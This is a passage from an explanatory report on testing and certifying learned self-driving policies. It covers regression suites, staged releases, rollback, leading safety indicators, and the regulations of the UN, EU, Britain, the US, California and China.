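A regression suite is a collection of scenes that every new version must handle. It should include past failures, the hazards behind each safety requirement and a sample of ordinary driving, because an update can break behaviour that nobody expected to change. The complete system must be tested on these scenes, since testing only Waymo's new prediction software could easily have missed the school-bus fault.

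The total number of failures can hide new ones. Suppose both versions drive the same 1,000 scenes:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 970 | 10 |
| **Old version fails** | 12 | 8 |

The new version fails 18 scenes, down from 20, but ten of those are scenes that the old version passed. To test whether the new version is better overall, engineers use only the 22 scenes in which the results differ. It passes 12 of these and fails 10, a difference that could easily be chance. If one of the ten new failures involves hitting a pedestrian, the team should hold back the release even if the overall score improves.

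A test suite also becomes less informative as developers use it. If they train on its failures and pick the highest-scoring of 20 versions, that version may score well partly because it has adapted to the suite's scenes. One remedy is for a separate team to keep some scenes private and run them only on versions that the developers propose to release.

### Staged release, rollback and reopening the case

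In a staged release, the developer first installs the update on a small part of the fleet. This limits the harm from an obvious fault, but a moderate increase in injuries takes a long time to detect. Suppose the old version has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has twice as many. The new version would average one injury crash in its first million miles, with a 37% chance of none. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 50 cars need almost five months to cover that distance.

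Developers therefore need indicators that respond sooner than injury rates, such as near misses, hard braking and traffic violations. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators to the UN's working group on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a collection of human driving to test how well different measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883 and time to collision had 0.832, where 0.5 is chance.

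These results are encouraging for rear-end crashes, but the distance to the vehicle ahead is of little use for judging the risk to a pedestrian behind a van. The warning levels may also differ for a learned policy, which can keep large gaps and still fail to recognise a person. Better indicators for the pedestrian claim are the smallest gap to anyone on foot and how often the collision check blocks the policy's path. If the check blocks three times as many paths after an update, the policy may have become more dangerous even though nobody has been hurt.

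The team should write down in advance which events will reopen the safety case. These could include an injured pedestrian, the same traffic violation occurring twice, or a rise in blocked paths above a set limit. They could also include changes outside the car, such as a new type of crossing or a first winter in a colder city. For each trigger, the team should name the claim it puts in doubt, so that engineers know what to retest.

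Rollback means reinstalling the previous version. This works only if that version is still compatible with the car's current maps, sensors and other software, so engineers have to test the rollback before they need it. Rolling back also restores any fault that the update fixed. If both versions are dangerous in heavy rain, the developer has to suspend driving in heavy rain instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

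### What authorities require

A UN forum approved the text of UN Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, but the regulation isn't in force yet. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the member countries of the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same content, but it isn't binding until a country puts it into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

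| Rules | Safety case | Audit | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Required | Of safety management and the choice of test scenarios | Required, along with reports of serious events |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Documents showing no unreasonable risk | Of safety management | Required |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations |
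| US federal rules | Voluntary | None before sale | Crash reports |
| California | Proposed in 2025 | Review of the permit application | At least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision |
| China's GB 44721 | Probably, because it follows the UN draft | Probably, for the same reason | Required by a separate standard |

None of these rules appears to require a car to explain its individual decisions in words, so a developer can apply for approval without a reasoning trace. Providing one doesn't replace any of the other evidence.

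Under the UN regulation, an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The details are still unsettled. In GlobalAutoRegs' records, Britain points out that some requirements have no matching rule for assessing them. Britain has also examined whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the car. This would suit companies that sell one driving policy to several carmakers, but Britain warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear.

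The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which the European Commission requires manufacturers to show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after the UN adopts the regulation. Supervised driving systems fall under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) instead, so a level 2 car with a VLA doesn't need the safety case described above.

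Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and makes it a crime for that company to withhold or falsify important safety information. For a learned policy, the criminal offence could matter more than any rule about explanations, because outsiders can't find a suppressed test result by inspecting the network.

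Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that the United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in force. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases and testing. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. California requires permits for testing and for public service. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

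China published GB 44721, its mandatory standard for level 3 and 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A developer can therefore probably reuse much, but not all, of its UN safety case in China.

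### Whether such a policy can be certified

The best argument against certification is that a test result covers only the tested scenes, and an authority needs a reason to expect similar behaviour in the rest. Engineers can often find that reason in the specification and code of hand-written software, but a learned policy gives them much less evidence. Gao and colleagues' turning test, in which a 4-degree rotation caused many new failures, suggests that passing one scene is weak evidence that a system will pass similar ones.

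Japan raised related concerns in an October 2026 paper for the UN working group, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper lists limited visibility into how end-to-end systems make decisions, trouble reproducing their behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Without knowing the root cause, a developer can show that a retrained policy handles the crash scenario, but not that retraining has removed the underlying fault.

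The best argument for certification is that authorities can judge whether a risk is acceptable without understanding every internal step. They license human drivers after a short test, without knowing how each driver's brain makes decisions. They can require much more of a car, including tests in thousands of scenes, an independent check on each planned path and continuous monitoring, and they can withdraw approval. Waymo's low injury rate also counts in favour of learned driving systems.

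The comparison with human drivers is limited, because a driving test relies partly on people resembling one another. An examiner can assume that someone who stops for an adult will also stop for a child in a costume, but can't assume this about a network. Waymo's record is also weaker support than it seems, because its system isn't purely end-to-end and the company collected most of the evidence after authorities had let it operate.

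Some of Japan's concerns have practical answers. If the car records everything needed to replay a crash, engineers can usually reproduce a decision and find its cause in that scene. But the replay doesn't reveal every other scene where the same weakness would appear.

It therefore seems reasonable to certify one version of a policy for a narrow set of roads, with an independent check and a limited first release. The same evidence wouldn't justify certifying a training method and every policy it produces. A proposal from the Netherlands moves towards certifying the method, because authorities would regulate how a company manages its data, training and updates without having to reapprove each updated model. Developers could then fix faults faster, but they would also have to judge for themselves whether an update had created a new fault.

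Japan wants the UN group to identify the problems with end-to-end systems, discuss whether they need separate requirements and then amend the rules. The group's current work plan runs to 2028, so the first developers to apply under Regulation No. 185 will probably do so before any such requirements exist.
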